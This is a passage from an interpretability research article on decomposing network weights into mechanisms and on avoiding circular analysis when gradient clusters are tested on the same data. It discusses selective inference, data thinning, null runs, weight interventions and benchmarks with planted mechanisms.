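The number of components is the most familiar choice. When Matena and Raffel increased it from 32 to 128 and 512, each old component had at least one counterpart in the larger set, and often several narrower ones. For example, a component for sentence pairs with contradictory words could split into one for colours and another for "cat" and "dog". Either level of detail might be right.

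L3D gave a more reassuring result on the network that squares its inputs. With three components it found three of the five mechanisms, and with 10 or 15 it left some of the extra ones unused. In the 67-million-parameter model, about three quarters of the subcomponents went unused. A high limit may therefore do little harm in these methods, but the number used still depends on how heavily training penalises each additional one, or on how many coefficients we keep.

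Rank is also partly a matter of choice. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a single rank-one subcomponent could serve two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed along its input direction and the other when they pointed the opposite way. They added a penalty on subcomponents that many inputs use, to encourage such pairs to separate, but they aren't confident it is the best choice. The opposite problem arises when a mechanism needs several dimensions, because rank-one pieces can then divide it in many equally good ways, just as many sets of vectors can span the same subspace.

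The choice of inputs also matters, at least in the targeted method. The two import lines used 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition of the four-layer model, but only 77 in the targeted one. One reason is that subcomponents can merge if they are always active together on the chosen inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* therefore recommends choosing inputs that separate the components of interest at the desired level of detail. Doing this well requires some idea of what those components are, which brings back part of the original circularity.

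We can measure how much the results depend on chance by repeating a decomposition from a different random start. For the full decomposition of the four-layer model, the average cosine similarity between the best-matching subcomponents of two runs was only 0.48 for their output directions and 0.51 for their input directions. The targeted runs on the import lines agreed much better. Some disagreement is harmless, since two runs can find the same many-dimensional mechanism but divide it differently. Agreement doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct, because both runs share assumptions about sparsity and rank that could produce the same error in both.

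## How to test a partition that was chosen from the same data

When we sort inputs by their gradients and then find that the clusters differ in curvature, the sorting alone may have produced the difference. Selecting data by some property and then reporting that property as a finding is a mistake that neuroscientists call circular analysis, or double dipping.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how large the error can be. They analysed brain scans of people who looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They picked out the voxels (small blocks of brain volume) that responded differently to any two conditions, and trained a classifier to identify the task and the kind of object from the activity there. They trained it on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered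 ones, but they had used all the runs to pick the voxels. The classifier identified both the task and the kind of object with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

When Kriegeskorte and colleagues picked the voxels with independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy at identifying the task also fell to chance, but accuracy at identifying the kind of object fell only to about 75%. The task result was therefore false, while the object result was real but exaggerated. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis that used the same data for selection and testing, although Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't think all of those papers' main claims are wrong.

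### A 13-fold difference from noise

Suppose that the gradients' components along some direction are pure noise, drawn from a standard Gaussian. Their average square is 1, so the pooled curvature is 1. We now split the inputs into two equal clusters at the median absolute value, which is 0.674:

$$\mathbb E\left[g^2\,\middle|\,|g|<0.674\right]\approx0.14,\qquad \mathbb E\left[g^2\,\middle|\,|g|>0.674\right]\approx1.86.$$

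One cluster has 13 times the curvature of the other, but no mechanism causes the difference. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar mistake, in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the groups respond to it differently.

A second brain scan would contain different noise, but recomputing the gradient on the same input gives the same answer. The inputs in the second cluster therefore do have 13 times as much curvature along this direction. This does not show that there are two kinds of input, because any quantity that varies will show a gap like this if we split its range in two.

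### Held-out inputs

The obvious remedy is to choose the clusters using some inputs and test them on others. This catches overfitting, such as the bias that kept noisy gradients in their own clusters, because the new gradients had no effect on the clusters' eigenvectors.

Held-out inputs don't help with the 13-fold difference, though, because we have to assign them to clusters before we can test anything. If we sort them by the same rule, we get 0.14 and 1.86 again. Kriegeskorte and colleagues could use independent data without this problem because they could identify the same voxels in the next scan.

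Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show the same problem with differences in means. They drew points from a single Gaussian distribution, clustered some of them and assigned the rest to the nearest clusters. A standard test on the assigned points still gave false positives far too often.

We could instead assign the new inputs by something other than the gradients we are testing, such as the words in the text or the gradients in other layers. In the noise example, any feature independent of the gradient would give both clusters a curvature of 1. But real features are rarely independent of the gradient. For example, the network's confidence affects the length of the gradient in every layer. Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* that testing a model on features left out of the fit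 is generally not meaningful without strong assumptions about how the features are related.

### Selective inference

Selective inference keeps all the data and corrects the test instead. An ordinary test calculates how often two groups with equal true means would end up at least as far apart as the observed groups. Gao and colleagues restrict this calculation to datasets in which the clustering algorithm returns the same two clusters.

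To calculate this, they push the two clusters together or pull them apart along the line between their means and check at which distances the algorithm still finds them. In one example the means were 4 units apart, and the algorithm found the same clusters at any distance above 2.8. The observed distance should therefore be compared only with distances above 2.8, which makes a distance of 4 much less surprising. By the same logic, a 13-fold difference after a median split is no evidence, because Gaussian noise always produces it.

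*Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) reports simulations in which a test that didn't correct for choosing the clusters from the same data found a difference between clusters with equal means 85% to 100% of the time. But the corrected tests compare cluster means, and every cluster in the mixture-of-curvature model has a mean of zero. Two clusters could therefore use entirely different mechanisms, and the test would correctly find no difference in their means.

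The assumptions also fit our problem poorly. Gao and colleagues need to know the variance or overestimate it. Chen and Gao remove this requirement but still assume that all inputs have the same covariance matrix, which rules out the differences in curvature we want to find. Their test also needs more inputs in the two clusters than dimensions, so we would first have to reduce the gradients to a small number of directions.

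### Data thinning

*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) splits every observation into two independent parts that add up to the original. We can then cluster the inputs using the first parts and test the clusters using the second. Each input keeps its cluster, so we don't have to assign new inputs to clusters.

This works well for the noise example. Dharamshi and colleagues describe a version for a single Gaussian number with a known mean, which here is zero. We draw a random share $Z$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(¼, ¼) distribution and divide the squared gradient into

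$$a=Zg^2,\qquad b=(1-Z)g^2.$$

The two parts are independent for any variance of $g$. If we split the inputs at the median of $a$ and estimate curvature as twice the average of $b$, both clusters have a curvature of 1, and the 13-fold difference disappears.

However, this also makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose the inputs form two equally large groups with curvatures of 0.2 and 1.8, a ninefold difference. Splitting at the median of $a$ puts only about 63% of the inputs in the right cluster, so $b$ differs between the clusters by a factor of only about 1.5. We could still detect this smaller difference with enough inputs.

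The main difficulty is extending the method to whole gradients. Dharamshi and colleagues prove that we can't split a single Gaussian vector into independent, informative parts without knowing its covariance matrix. For a gradient, that matrix is its cluster's curvature, which we are trying to estimate.

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, examine the effect of using the pooled matrix instead of each cluster's own. Within cluster $k$, the two parts of each gradient then have a covariance proportional to $F_k-F$, so they are most dependent in the clusters whose matrices differ most from the pooled one. If the curvature along some direction is 1 in a cluster and 0.1 in the pooled matrix, the two parts have a correlation of 0.82 along that direction. If we then split this cluster in two without good reason,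 the second parts would wrongly appear to confirm the split. Avoiding this requires each cluster's own matrix, which we can't compute without the right clusters. Hivert and colleagues call this problem circular.

Thinning may still help us choose the number of clusters. Neufeld and colleagues simulated data with four and with ten clusters. When they fitted and tested on the same data, the error kept falling as they added clusters. With thinned data, the average error was lowest at the true number of clusters. Their data followed gamma distributions with a known shape, as the squares of zero-mean Gaussian gradients would. We could thin the diagonal of the Fisher in the same way only if the gradient's entries were Gaussian and independent within each cluster, and that seems unlikely.

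### Null runs

We can also repeat the whole analysis on artificial gradients that have no clusters. A simple way to make one is to add up all the real gradients with random weights:

$$g^*=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=1}^N\xi_n g_n,$$

where each $\xi_n$ is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. These artificial gradients follow a single Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the empirical Fisher of the real data, so the pooled curvature is preserved but the clusters are not. We then repeat every step on them, including the choice of the number of clusters and any selection of the best of several runs. In the noise example, the null run also gives a 13-fold difference, so we would know not to take ours seriously.

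A partition can beat this null run even when the inputs have no clusters, because real gradients may not be Gaussian. Suppose the components along a direction follow a Laplace distribution, which has a single peak, like a Gaussian, but produces extreme values more often. With the same median split, one half then has 29 times the curvature of the other, which is more than twice the ratio in the null run.

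A better null run would preserve everything we already know about the gradients. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) recommends testing new claims against models that already include established facts, and estimates that circular reasoning has affected more than 3,000 studies in that field. We know that inputs with the same output token tend to have similar gradients, so a null run should keep this similarity. For example, we could split each gradient by layer and shuffle the pieces within each layer among inputs with the same output token and similar confidence. If the real clusters are no more consistent across layers than the shuffled ones, the token and the confidence may be enough to explain them. This test would miss a mechanism that lies within a single layer, because shuffling leaves each layer's own clusters intact.

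### Agreement between partitions

Researchers often check whether they get the same clusters with a different random seed, number of clusters or set of features. The median split would pass the first two checks, because any large sample of the noise gives a threshold close to 0.674, and splitting into four equal groups cuts each half in two. So a partition can be stable without reflecting any mechanism.

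Agreement between two features is also weak evidence if both depend on the current token, as gradients and activations do. Partitions can also agree by chance. Two random partitions of the data into 400 equal clusters agree on about 99.5% of pairs of inputs, because both put nearly every pair in different clusters. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 on average for unrelated ones.

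Disagreement between seeds can be more informative than agreement. If every seed gives a very different partition, we have little reason to trust any particular one. There may still be distinct mechanisms, though, because the same inputs can have more than one useful partition. For example, the same sentences can be sorted by language or by subject, and both partitions may be useful.

### Intervening on the weights

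The strongest test is to change the weights along the direction we found for one cluster and see which predictions change. If the cluster has its own mechanism, predictions on its held-out inputs should change a lot, and predictions on other inputs should change little.

But this test can be circular too, because a small step changes an input's predictions in proportion to the input's curvature in the direction of the step. In the noise example, such a step would change the second cluster's predictions 13 times as much as the first's. This objection partly applies to the perturbation tests for NPEFF, because Matena and Raffel chose which inputs to test by how much of each input's curvature a component explained.

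We need an intervention whose result doesn't follow from how we chose the clusters. One option is to assign held-out inputs to clusters without using their gradients, for example by training a classifier to predict the cluster from the text. Another is to make a large change to the weights. A third is to predict what the model will do after the intervention, not only which inputs will be affected. The experiment that swapped the short names of numpy and pandas is convincing because it tested a prediction of what the model would do.

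A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Use one part of the data to find the clusters and their directions.
2. Write down which inputs and behaviours should change, and by how much.
3. Assign held-out inputs to the clusters, and match each one with an input from another cluster that has a similar output token, confidence and total curvature.
4. Shift the weights along each cluster's direction, or remove that direction from the weights, and measure the changes on both sets of inputs.
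5. Repeat with random directions and equally large changes to the weights.

Matching matters because some predictions are easier to disrupt than others, whatever we change. We also have to allow for overlap between mechanisms. In the two-weight example, a small step along the rare mechanism affects the common inputs a quarter as much as the rare ones, even though the partition is correct. A step at right angles to the common mechanism doesn't affect the common inputs, and it still has 75% of the first step's effect on the rare ones.

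Several results would count against the partition:

| Result on held-out inputs | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A cluster changes no more than its matched inputs | The cluster has no mechanism of its own, or we found the wrong direction |
| Only some of a cluster's inputs change | The cluster mixes inputs that use different mechanisms |
| Two clusters change together, whichever direction we use | They share a mechanism, and we should merge them |
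| The effect changes gradually across the boundary between clusters | The boundary is arbitrary |

The last result would show that the median split is arbitrary. Inputs with gradients of 0.66 and 0.69 are in different clusters, but their curvature differs by only 9%. If a partition separated two real groups, we would expect few inputs near the boundary and a clear difference between the two sides.

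Passing the test is stronger evidence for the clusters than for the exact directions, because a step along the inaccurate pooled eigenvector at 93 degrees would also pass.

### Small steps and full removal

Curvature describes the effect of small changes to the weights, but a mechanism's importance may only become clear when we remove it. Measuring curvature and removing the mechanism can give different results for several reasons.

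One is redundancy. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question using two mechanisms with strengths $a$ and $b$, and the logit for the right answer is $5a+5b$. With both strengths at 1, the network gives the right answer a probability of 99.995%. Removing either mechanism lowers this only to 99.3%, but removing both lowers it to 50%.

The curvature along either mechanism is 0.001 at first, but after we remove one, the curvature along the other rises about 150-fold. Testing with small steps or single removals would therefore make both mechanisms look unimportant. Before we reject a cluster because removing its direction had little effect, we should try removing several directions at once. With 400 directions there are 79,800 pairs, so we would need a way to choose which to try.

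Products of weights cause a different disagreement between curvature and the effect of removing a weight. Let the output be $f=w_1w_2$, with $w_1=4$ and $w_2=0.25$, so that $f=1$. The derivative is 0.25 with respect to $w_1$ and 4 with respect to $w_2$. The Gauss-Newton curvature for squared error is therefore 256 times as high along the smaller weight, but removing either weight reduces the output to zero. Measuring each step relative to the size of the weight would correct this, because a 1% change in either weight changes the output by 1%.

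That correction doesn't solve the whole problem. If we increase $w_1$ by a fraction $t$ and decrease $w_2$ by the same fraction, the output becomes

$$f=4(1+t)\times0.25(1-t)=1-t^2.$$

The first derivative at $t=0$ is zero, so the Gauss-Newton curvature is zero in this direction. But at $t=1$ the output has disappeared. Deep networks multiply weights from many layers, so we should expect such cases to be common.

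Full removal has problems of its own. To remove a unit vector $v$ from the weights $\theta$, we subtract the part of the weights that lies along it:

$$\theta'=\theta-(v\cdot\theta)\,v.$$

Removing the weights' component along $v$ does nothing if that component is zero, even if the predictions are very sensitive to that direction. With 19 million weights, the component along a random direction is typically only about 0.02% of the length of the weight vector. We might therefore have to shift the weights along $v$ by a chosen distance instead, or remove a larger part of a weight matrix.

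Large changes can also produce activations that the later layers never received during training, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the mechanism we meant to remove. A better test uses a range of step sizes, from very small to full removal, and checks whether the same inputs are affected at each size. If the affected inputs change with step size, we can't infer what the direction does from the curvature alone.

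### Benchmarks with planted mechanisms

We can measure how often a method finds the right clusters only if we know what they are. This requires a network with mechanisms that we planted ourselves. To be a fair test, the benchmark should include:

- A record of which inputs use each mechanism and which weights implement it. Otherwise we could check the clusters but not the directions.
- Mechanisms that overlap in weight space, with some much rarer than others. If they were all perpendicular and their curvatures differed, the pooled eigenvectors would already be enough.
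- Inputs that use several mechanisms, including some mechanisms that usually occur together.
- Different mechanisms that lead to the same answer, and single mechanisms that lead to different answers, so that sorting by output can't succeed.
- Variation in confidence that is unrelated to the mechanisms.
- Redundant mechanisms and mechanisms that span several layers, so that small steps and full removal sometimes disagree.
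- Networks whose inputs vary continuously and have no clusters to find, where a good method should report none.

Sparse parity falls well short of this because each input belongs to only one subtask. To keep the benchmark itself from introducing circularity, we should also choose a method's settings on some of the networks and score it on others, without revealing how many mechanisms those contain.

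It is hard to build a realistic network whose mechanisms we know. If we train the network, we know the tasks but not how it solves them. We can write the weights ourselves so that we know the mechanisms, but the network may then be unlike anything that training would produce. A good benchmark would probably need both trained and hand-written networks.

A method that fails on such a benchmark is unlikely to work on a language model, which is a harder case. Success would be less conclusive, because it would show only that the method can find the kinds of mechanism we thought to plant. A language model might use many more mechanisms on each token, or its computations might not divide into low-dimensional subspaces at all. We would still have to test the clusters in the language model by intervening on its weights.
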